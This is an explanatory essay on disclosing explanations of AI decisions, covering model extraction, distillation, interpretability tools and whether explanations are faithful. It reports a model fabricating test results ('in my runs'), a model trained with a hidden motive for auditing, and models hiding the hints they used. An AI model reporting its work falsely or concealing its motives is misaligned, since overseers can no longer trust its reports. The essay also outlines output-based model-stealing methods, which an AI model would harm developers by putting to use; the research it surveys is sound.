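| Anchors, which gives conditions that almost guarantee the result | 45.44 | 14.16 |

Suppose 10,000 people are in the training data and another 10,000 are not. With LIME's default settings, the attacker would correctly identify about 1,026 members and wrongly flag about 10 non-members. After the defence, the attacker would correctly identify about 12 members and still wrongly flag about 10 non-members, so being flagged would be very weak evidence that someone was in the training data.

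The default figures probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, partly because the attacker started with some of the real training data. When the attacker used separate data instead, the rate for LIME fell from 10.26% to 4.6%, though SHAP's stayed at about 5%. The researchers also trained the attack to distinguish members from non-members that came from a different kind of data. When they drew both groups from the same source, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising different kinds of images.

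For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, the defence searches for settings that leak less. For other methods, it caps extreme values, removes very small ones and adds random noise. The researchers report an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A blank explanation would score perfectly on that measure, so the small loss is weak evidence that the altered explanations still help anyone.

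The tests also included differentially private training, which adds noise as the model learns. This mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the model, but it reduced the models' performance by between 2.5% and 10%. In these tests, it protected Integrated Gradients better on one set of photographs, and LIME much worse on traffic signs.

An explanation may also expose the person who receives it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact SHAP values can reveal every input to a linear model. The lender's attributions can reveal inputs in the same way. A stranger who knows the weights and finds a letter listing only −24, +6 and +2 can divide those numbers by −8, 2 and 0.5 to recover three missed payments, three years at the address and a four-year-old account. Private training doesn't prevent this, because the applicant was never in the training data.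 The lender has to treat the letter as confidential even if it leaves out the applicant's record.

### Rounding, noise and query limits

Rounding protects a single answer better than a long series. If the lender rounds its nearest-point counterfactual to −0.70, +0.18 and +0.04, the weights appear to be in the ratio −17.5 : 4.5 : 1 instead of the true −16 : 4 : 1. But an applicant 60 points short would receive −7.03, +1.76 and +0.44, which give the ratio almost exactly. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only decisions.

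Noise has a similar weakness, because a copier can average it away. If the lender adds fresh noise of about 1 point to each reported slope, the average of 100 reports will typically be within 0.1 of the truth. The lender could give the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a question, but the copier could then ask about slightly different records. Noise also harms honest applicants, who may dispute the wrong entry. Oksuz and colleagues cite one test in which altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

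Protecting one of a model's outputs does not protect the others. In another study they review, a defence disguised a model's probabilities but not its explanations, and membership attacks still scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Query limits address the main danger directly, since they let a person contest one decision but block a program from asking a million questions. However, one copier can use many accounts. A lender can check identities, which it must do before lending anyway, but a service that sells answers online will find this harder. Limits also cannot protect a formula that someone can work out from four answers. A lender with such a formula has to choose between giving vague explanations and accepting that its rule will become known.

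### Copying a language model

Oksuz and colleagues found few mature attacks that exploit explanations of text models, so the figures for photographs and tables may not apply to text. There is better evidence about disclosing a language model's probabilities and reasoning text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token it might write next. Some developers have let customers see these probabilities. In its last step, the model turns a few thousand internal numbers into scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same few thousand patterns. Someone who collects enough lists can work out the number of patterns, which is the model's width, and much of what the last layer contains.

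In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used model outputs to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, apart from an ambiguity that the outputs cannot resolve. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The last layer is a small part of a large model. In a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, it would hold about 410 million weights, or 0.6% of the total.

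A competitor can do more damage by copying what the model writes. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text produced by another, without needing the other's weights. Reasoning text, the working that a model writes before its answer, is especially valuable for this because it contains the steps as well as the result. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, that it had prepared with its own large model. One of the smaller models solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size trained by trial and error instead.

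OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model and showed users a summary instead. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) cites competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and the company's wish to monitor the reasoning. Users can learn from a summary roughly how the model reached its answer, but it gives anyone trying to copy the model much less to train on than the full reasoning would.

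Hiding the reasoning does not stop people from copying the answers or asking the model to write out its steps. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A limit on each account would have done little, because the average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

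Judging by the same numbers, a developer could probably disclose more to someone contesting a decision without undue risk. If an agency used a language model to refuse someone a benefit, she would need the reasoning text from only one case, whereas DeepSeek used hundreds of thousands of examples. The agency could give her or her expert the full text, after removing other people's data, and a competitor would gain almost nothing from it. Labelled internal features from the same case would have to be checked separately for what they reveal.

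## Interpretability outputs as a substitute for the weights

An agency that uses a language model can list the documents the model read, but the list reveals little about how the model used them. Disclosing the weights would let others copy the model, and hardly anyone could make sense of them. The proposal is to keep the weights secret and disclose interpretability outputs, which are research findings about a model's internal workings, such as a labelled internal feature or a graph of which features influenced an answer.

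Substituting interpretability findings for the weights is useful only for models that, unlike the invented lender's formula, nobody can read directly. An owner can also publish one finding and withhold another, which is an advantage over disclosing weights.

### How researchers find and test internal features

For each token in a text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Activations change with the text, but the weights stay the same once training ends.

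Researchers often look for patterns across a whole list of activations, because a single number may respond to several unrelated things. One tool for finding the patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time:

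1. They ran text through Claude and recorded the activations at its middle layer.
2. They trained the autoencoder to rebuild each list from features. A feature is a fixed pattern of numbers, which the autoencoder multiplies by a strength. The training minimised the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty that grew with the total strength of the features used.
3. For each feature they studied, they collected the texts on which it was strongest, which suggested a label. One feature was strongest on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.
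4. They tested labels by having another model rate how well roughly 1,000 examples fitted each one, and by changing a feature's strength to see whether Claude's output changed to match.

The penalty in the second step keeps the description short. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, and the autoencoder had learned three features: "illness" with the pattern (1, 0), "money" with (0, 1), and "sick pay" with (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal exactly 3 × illness + 4 × money, and also exactly 5 × sick pay. The second description has a total strength of 5 instead of 7, so training favours it, and a reader sees one feature instead of two.

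The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The lists rebuilt from these features captured at least 65% of the variation in the layer's original lists, so labeling every feature could still leave up to 35% of that variation unexplained.

Researchers can also label single neurons, which are units of the model itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could describe a model's calculations using as few neurons as autoencoder features. If this holds for other models, an owner could skip the autoencoder, and an outside examiner would have one less tool to check.

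### Tracing an answer and summarising a state

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced those features in another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. For each prompt, they then made an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influenced one another and the final answer. They added terms for the replacement model's errors, removed links that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand.

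In one example, the researchers asked Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer. The graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The researchers tested it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself and recording the change. Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and gave answers that were not capitals when they suppressed the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength, which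 is more drastic than switching them off. Anyone who discloses such a test should therefore state how strong the intervention was.

Features and graphs still need an expert to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to produce plain-language summaries instead. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the second learns to rebuild the list from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original, and after training they recovered 60% to 80% of the variation. A close match is evidence that the text carries information about the model's internal state, but it does not guarantee that each sentence is true, and the summaries sometimes contain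 made-up details.

These summaries helped the researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The summaries suggested that the model had registered the user as a native Russian speaker before it began to reply. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

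### What Anthropic has published about closed models

Anthropic keeps the weights of all these Claude models secret, but it has published every kind of output described above. It now also includes such outputs in system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, discussed labelled features such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

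Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 quotes plain-language summaries of internal states. An automated investigator read conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the summaries differed from what the model had written. In one conversation, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running the code. The summary of its internal state at that point described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

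| Publication | What readers could see | What Anthropic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Pages for individual features, with texts on which each was active | The model's size, the units on some charts, and exactly how the model splits text into tokens |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Interactive graphs, feature labels and the results of suppression tests | The weights, and the replacement model that others would need to draw new graphs |
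| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Excerpts from summaries for Claude, along with training code and working tools for several open models | The working tools for Claude |
| Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Ten patterns of behaviour, with quoted summaries for two of them | Examples of the other eight, and how often each pattern occurred |

The tools for Claude have not been released. The program that writes the summaries is a modified copy of Claude, so releasing it would give away much of what the secrecy protects, while releasing a few paragraphs of its output would not.

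These publications are good evidence that a developer can disclose findings without releasing its model, but weaker evidence that it could produce a useful finding on request. Lindsey's team estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. If the same rate applied to benefit decisions, three out of four claimants would learn little from a graph. The rate could well be lower, since a claimant's file is much longer than a one-sentence prompt about Dallas. The summaries in the September card also came from an early snapshot of the model, whereas an agency would have to test the version that handled the claim.

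Open models are a much easier case. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts feature collections for models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, along with tools for tracing their answers. An agency that used one of these models unchanged would have no weights to protect, and outsiders could repeat its analysis.

### How much a small disclosure can give away

A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. A 1-megabyte disclosure holds 8 million bits, which is 1/200,000 as many, so no analysis of the disclosure could recover the model. Even if the weights could be compressed to 4 bits each and still make a usable copy, the disclosure would be only 1/50,000 the size of that copy.

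This calculation assumes that the reader starts with none of the model's weights. Suppose an agency adapts an open model to benefit claims by adding 10 million weights of its own. Those weights take up only 20 megabytes, so a 1-megabyte disclosure could hold a twentieth of what the agency wants to keep secret.

Some interpretability outputs are also far larger than a megabyte. If a layer's lists had 4,096 numbers each, the patterns for 34 million features would contain about 140 billion numbers, more than the 100 billion weights in the example. An owner who publishes a page of labels can therefore rely on the size argument, but it doesn't apply to publishing the whole collection.

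Even a very short disclosure can reveal something valuable, such as a new training technique that may fit in a paragraph or a one-line phrase that reliably turns refusals into approvals. Anthropic withheld even a single number, the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, because it considers the model proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read each disclosure before release and consider what a rival or an attacker could do with it. Features tied to a model's safety behaviour are the hardest to judge, because a finding that lets outsiders check a safeguard may also help someone get around it.

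### A refused benefit claim

An invented example shows what such a disclosure might look like. A woman with severe arthritis applies for a home-care allowance, which is for people who will need daily help for at least six months. A language model reads her papers and recommends refusal, and a caseworker follows the recommendation. The agency sends her this note:

> A caseworker refused your claim after reading a recommendation from a language model. The allowance is for people who will need daily help for at least six months. The model recommended refusal in all 20 runs on your papers. The sentence that mattered most was in your doctor's letter of 12 October: "She is recovering well and should be back to normal by Christmas." When we removed it, the model recommended approval in 18 of 20 runs. That sentence strongly activated an internal feature that our engineers had labelled "short-term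 illness". When we switched the feature off and left your papers unchanged, the model recommended approval in 17 of 20 runs. We also switched off ten other equally active features, one at a time, and none of these tests produced more than one approval in 20 runs. The label is our engineers' interpretation and may be wrong. If you will need daily help for six months or more, you can appeal by sending us evidence of this. Your representative can ask to inspect the full test record in confidence.

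The note helps her contest the refusal because the doctor's sentence was about a chest infection. She needs daily help for her arthritis, which will not go away. Every fact in her file was correct, so a list of inputs would not have revealed the mistake. With the note, she can ask her doctor for a letter that distinguishes the two conditions.

Most of that help comes from removing the sentence and running the model again, which takes no interpretability research. The feature adds a likely reason the sentence mattered. Without it, she might wonder whether the model had reacted to the mention of Christmas.

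Internal features would be more useful if the cause were spread throughout her papers. Fraser-Taliente's team found that summaries identified a user's gender or occupation from context, and the Russian replies arose from subtle cues about the user's first language. If switching off a feature labelled "non-native English speaker" turned the refusal into an approval, she would have evidence of discrimination that deleting any one sentence might not have revealed. The agency would need to run this suppression test because a model can represent someone's first language without using it in the decision.

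The note explains only the recommendation, so a caseworker who had other reasons would have to add them. The claimant must also trust that the agency tested the model that handled her claim. And a convincing explanation may discourage her from appealing. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes University College Dublin research in which explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in court rulings against them and reduced their intention to appeal. This would be good if the rulings were right, but could leave more mistakes uncorrected if they were wrong. The agency should therefore tell her, as this note does, what she would have to prove.

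The note would hardly help a competitor. It is under 2 kilobytes, so even if every bit revealed something new about a 200-gigabyte model, a competitor would need more than 100 million such notes to match the weights. The note gives the feature's label but not the pattern of numbers behind it, and that pattern would be of little use without the model. A competitor could learn more by pooling thousands of notes, but mostly about how the agency applies a benefit rule that is already public.

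An attacker who can only submit papers learns that signs of a short illness count against a claim, which the six-month rule already implies. The danger would be much greater if the agency also let people submit trial letters and told them how active the feature was each time, so it should disclose only the results of tests it has already run.

Later claimants could game this to some extent by asking their doctors not to mention recovery. For a claimant like this one, leaving out the remark would make the file less misleading, but someone with a broken wrist could do the same to get an allowance she should not have. The agency can prevent this by asking doctors on its form how long the need for daily help will last. Claimants would then gain nothing from a doctor's silence, and a false answer would be a lie that the agency could check.

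Cost may determine how often an agency can send notes like this. Adding plain-language summaries would be expensive because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A 300-token summary for each token in a 5,000-token file would total 1.5 million tokens, or $60 per claim at the $40 per million output tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Summarizing only 50 tokens would cost 60 cents, but somebody would have to choose them.

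### Interpretability as legal evidence

No court or agency is publicly known to have accepted an interpretability output as the explanation of a decision. Some regulated companies are interested in these methods, however. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, presented by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), two Barclays analysts described how they monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces features and graphs. A bank can use such a method internally without persuading a regulator that the results are sound.

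Supporters can point to the case about the €10 phone contract, in which the EU court required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. A language model asked for its reasons will write a fluent answer that may have no connection with the calculation behind the decision. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophy paper on whether a machine's statements about itself can count as evidence, sets a test for interpretability results. Researchers must identify an internal state independently of the statements it is supposed to explain, then change that state while keeping the prompt the same.

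The suppression test in the claimant's note follows the same approach, because the agency switched off a feature without altering her papers. It matters that the engineers had labelled the feature beforehand. If they had chosen the label after seeing the result, they could have picked whichever one made the refusal look reasonable. Lindsey's team also fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of suppression.

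Some evidence suggests that these outputs can also help an examiner who has no access to the training data. Anthropic trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with plain-language summaries, and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Because the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time with the summaries, an examiner could use them as leads but should not treat a clean result as proof that nothing is wrong.

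The most direct challenge is Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines whether two competent analysts would report the same thing. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems will have to file documents describing the system's "general logic", and people affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation of the main elements. Mahale's analyses looked for circuits, the sets of internal connections that account for a behaviour, in GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. The behaviour studied was completing sentences with the right person's name. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already found that several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour in tiny networks.

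Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to suppress a component and how to score the result, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common (28%) to its late layers. Fixing the scoring method, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the disagreement only to 59%.

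Mahale also tested statements written for the claimant, who has no use for a statement about layers. These begin with the part of the input that mattered. Even on the simplest version, which had only two possible answers, pairs of analyses disagreed 39.5% of the time. None of the statements met the loosest standard Mahale considers, under which a company could file a finding only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses agreed on it.

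The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale leaves open whether larger models would give the same result. The findings had some value, since they agreed with one another more often than random circuits of the same size did. But the study suggests that an agency that can choose its method after seeing a claim can also choose its explanation. A regulator could require agencies to publish their test procedure in advance and to report any reasonable variation that gives a different answer. The claimant's note is less exposed to this problem than a circuit would be, because anyone with access to the model could remove the same sentence and count the approvals.

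Other sceptics doubt that an account of a model's internals is the right thing to disclose. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses systems that carry out many steps, such as searching databases and using other programs. It predicts that compliance with explanation laws will depend more on reconstructing the inputs, actions, approvals and outcome than on the model's written reasoning. A log of these could show that a system had opened another claimant's record, and it would cost far less than studying internal features. The agency should disclose this log first. But even a perfect log would not have explained how the model came to treat arthritis as a short-term illness.

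SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on recent scholarship, describes a Polish legal scholar's argument that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction". It also cites three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision about someone was wrong. The claimant's note has the same limitation. It identifies what drove the recommendation, but she needs the six-month rule and her medical history to see that the recommendation was mistaken. An explanation can still be useful if it shows her what to check.

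The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026), goes further. He argues that if explanations of a black box are always right, it is no longer a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them. The second claim is too strong, because people sensibly rely on medical tests that are sometimes wrong, provided they know roughly how often. Nobody yet knows how often most interpretability outputs are wrong about decisions like this one.

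Kayser-Bril wants legislators to require human-readable models wherever they perform as well as black boxes. No human-readable model can handle doctors' letters, but the agency could split the work, as the lender could with bank statements. Its language model would only extract facts, and ordinary code would apply the six-month rule. The claimant would then see the entry "expected duration of need: two months" and could correct it without hearing about internal features. Interpretability outputs are most worthwhile where an agency cannot split the work because the model has to weigh a whole file and reach a judgement.

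## Whether a disclosed explanation is true

To learn how often explanations are wrong, an examiner needs a way to test a single one for faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually produced the decision. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, because a convincing explanation can be false. It also differs from predictive accuracy. A lender's score might forecast repayment very well while the lender gives the wrong reasons in its refusal letters. A faithful explanation can also describe a mistaken decision, as an accurate account of the faulty Arkansas home-care software would have done.

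An explanation implies predictions that an examiner can test. If it lists an input as very important, changing that input should change the result a lot. The examiner can make the change, run the model again and compare the result with the prediction.

### A letter that sounds right

Suppose the invented lender sends its refused applicant a letter comparing her with a typical applicant, who scores 46 to her 24. The lender attributes 16 of the 22 missing points to her short time at her address, 4 to missed payments and 2 to the age of her account. It has swapped the first two figures, but the letter still looks plausible because these are familiar reasons for refusing credit and the points add up to the right total. The table shows what happens when an examiner replaces her inputs one at a time with the typical values.

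| Change to her record | Result the letter implies | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Five years at the address instead of three | 40, approved | 28, refused |
| One missed payment instead of three | 28, refused | 40, approved |
| An eight-year-old account instead of a four-year-old one | 26, refused | 26, refused |

The letter is wrong by 12 points, 12 points and 0 points, an average error of 8. An applicant who believed it might wait two years at the same address, reach a score of 29 and be refused again.

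Neural networks are harder to test because their inputs interact. If a network refuses everyone who has either a recent missed payment or a new account, an applicant with both problems gains nothing from fixing just one. An examiner who changed her inputs only one at a time could conclude that neither mattered, so the examiner also has to change them together. Some changes produce records unlike any real person's, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year-old account, and the model's answers to those may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

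Passing the test does not make an explanation useful. "We refused you because you scored below 30" is faithful but does not explain the score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of an explanation that merely repeats the model's output.

### The owner chooses the explanation

Engineers who explain a model for their own use want to find its faults. But a lender that must send the explanation to someone who may challenge the decision has a reason to prefer one that looks lawful and discourages an appeal.

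An explanation can mislead an applicant without stating anything false. Suppose the lender compares her with other people it refused, who on average have three missed payments, five years at their address and a six-year-old account. Her missed payments now account for none of the difference, her address for −4 and her account for −1. The lender could truthfully report that her main weakness, compared with this group, was her short time at her address. That would mislead her, but it would pass the examiner's test if the examiner used the same group.

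The law only partly addresses whether an explanation is true. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats an argument from 2017 that data protection rights offer weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful. In the case of CK's phone contract, however, where the disclosed score did not match the refusal, the EU court required an account of the real procedure. The ruling leaves open how a court would check that account.

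Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, doubt that anyone could. Their subject is explanations that an owner generates after the decision, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, for models that take in tables of personal data. The argument runs as follows:

1. People often want an explanation so that they can contest a decision, which puts their interests in conflict with the owner's.
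2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each explanation method summarises one aspect of the model's behaviour.
3. The owner chooses the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation.
4. Outsiders cannot show that the owner chose wrongly, because there is no correct explanation to hold the choice against.
5. To check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to query the model. But an examiner who can do that can test the model directly and ignore the explanation.

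They conclude that such explanations are trivial or harmful when the parties are opposed. At worst, an explanation persuades people that a decision was objective when it was not.

### How far methods disagree

The evidence for the third premise is strong. Bordt's team found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a well-known set of German credit data. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model also worked on a second model that had reached the same decision. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet the same attribution method could explain a shared prediction differently for each model. On breast cancer data, the attributions for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels.

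*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models. The methods often gave conflicting explanations, and 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into this problem in their own work. They had no principled way to resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reported a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, where 1 means the methods rank features in the same order of importance and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

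That later paper argues that much of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods calculate different quantities, which need not match. The applicant's address contributed +6 against one baseline and −4 against another, and both figures were right. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise finds that a relevant input can look irrelevant against a different baseline. Disagreement is evidence of a faulty method only when everything else is equal, for instance when one method gives a different order on each run with the same settings.

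Bordt and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that the methods measure different things, but object that the owner decides which of them the applicant sees. They are right about that, because a scientist can report several quantities and explain each one, but a refusal letter usually has room for only one list of reasons.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove much either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different methods agree about them more often. Researchers have also shown that explanations can conceal a forbidden input, so a dishonest owner could hide a model's use of race or sex. An explanation that omits them is therefore not evidence that the model ignores them.

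### Replies to the argument

The first premise fits a private lender well. A public agency is supposed to want the right answer, but Houston and Idaho fought in court to defend scores that people could not check. Regulators can give owners more reason to be honest by inspecting explanations regularly, because an owner caught giving one false explanation then has more to lose.

The second premise is true of complicated models, but the fourth does not follow from it. Even if many explanations are acceptable, some are plainly false, and an examiner could prove that the swapped letter was one of them. A counterfactual is also either true or false of a given model. But an examiner cannot easily prove that the owner picked the most convenient of a hundred true statements.

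Rules can limit that choice. The American commentary on refusal letters describes two comparison groups, neither of which is other refused applicants. A regulator could also fix the method and its settings in advance. The owner would still choose the model, which partly determines the explanation, but would find it much harder to tailor an explanation to one awkward case.

The fifth premise does not account for the applicant, who usually has no examiner and no access to the model. She needs to know whether to correct her record, gather evidence or give up. An examiner also benefits from knowing which of several hundred inputs to try first. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) are also pessimistic about counterfactuals that the owner selects, partly because such counterfactuals are poor at exposing errors in data or computation. Huang and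 Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own. In Arkansas, a woman with diabetes could have asked how many hours of care she would get without diabetes. If the answer had been the same, she would have had grounds to suspect the software.

The argument is therefore a good reason not to let an owner's explanation settle a dispute, but it gives little reason to stop requiring explanations, since they can still prompt someone to raise a dispute.

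Günther's paper, a sequel from the same research group, adds that a true explanation may reveal nothing about how the model treats anyone else. The paper's test starts with all the models that would have given an applicant the same result, then keeps only those that would also have given her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models produce fewer patterns of results for a random sample of other people than the full set does.

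By this definition, the slope of the lender's formula is very informative because it reveals all three weights. But suppose the lender adds a ripple that never moves a score by more than 0.01 points. If the ripple is steep enough, the slope for missed payments at the applicant's exact record could be +50, even though each missed payment still lowers the score by about 8 points. An explanation reporting +50 would be true but worthless. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for attributions on decision trees of unlimited depth, and for counterfactuals that do not have to be the closest.

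These proofs allow for models far more erratic than most real ones. The same explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple or stable. The lender could add that it approves everyone with at most two missed payments, at least three years at their address and an account at least four years old. That statement covers every applicant who meets those conditions, so one rejection among them would disprove it.

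### When a model writes its own reasons

The reasoning text a language model writes before its answer looks like a ready-made explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines this text as faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

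In one common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model mentioned the hint. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used such hints without acknowledging them.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 open models and collected 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its working but not in the answer it gave the user. In another 11.8%, it didn't acknowledge the hint in either. Reading the working as well as the answer would therefore have reduced the share of cases in which a reader missed the hint from about two thirds to about one eighth. An agency that gives a claimant only the model's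 closing explanation may leave out the information she most needs.

The exact rates depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that two ways of scoring the same outputs rated 69.7% and 82.6% of them faithful, and that results varied with the model family and the type of hint. Planted hints are also artificial, but the 2025 study of reasoning "in the wild" used ordinary test questions and found that some models gave the same answer to contradictory questions and justified it with different arguments. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

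Researchers can also alter the reasoning text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four established methods: asking for an answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the text, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with the filler, it did not depend on the reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary to the answer. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, 91% to 93% were necessary on mathematics problems, but only 36% to 40% when the models judged whether a text was positive or negative. Deciding a benefit claim from a file of letters is probably more like judging a text than solving a mathematics problem.

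A sentence in an explanation can be true even if deleting it doesn't change the decision. If a model writes "the rule requires six months" and the rule is also in its instructions, the decision will be the same without the sentence, even though the rule decided the case. These figures are better evidence that the text is incomplete or redundant than that it is false. They also date from March 2026, before the current leading models.

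*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) attributes to Parcalabescu and Frank the deeper objection that all such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. This matters less to a claimant than to an examiner looking for a hidden motive. If the model's explanation cites a sentence in the claimant's doctor's letter as the reason for its recommendation, and removing the sentence reverses the recommendation, she has what she needs for an appeal. The hidden motive, however, may show up only in cases nobody has tried.

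An agency also cannot rely on a good result from elsewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on these measures, warns that they remain tied to particular tasks, and that a model trained to improve on one may not improve on another. An agency would have to test the written reasoning on its own claims.

### Graphs, features and neurons

Interpretability outputs do not fully avoid this problem, because they are incomplete. Even an attribution graph that gives satisfying insight leaves out part of the calculation, and it is uncertain how large that part is.

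An older test of learned features suggests that the missing part can matter. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a model predicts text when its activations at one layer are replaced with a version rebuilt from features. The model typically fell to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Converting a loss of accuracy into computing power is difficult, as Neel Nanda replied, and tools may have improved since. Still, an owner who discloses a graph should report how much of the result passes through its error terms.

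Researchers also disagree about what the basic unit of an explanation should be. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the standard view that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the early evidence and could study neurons directly, without first extracting features. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. By that count, roughly 90% of the units in one open model have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how an analyst treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

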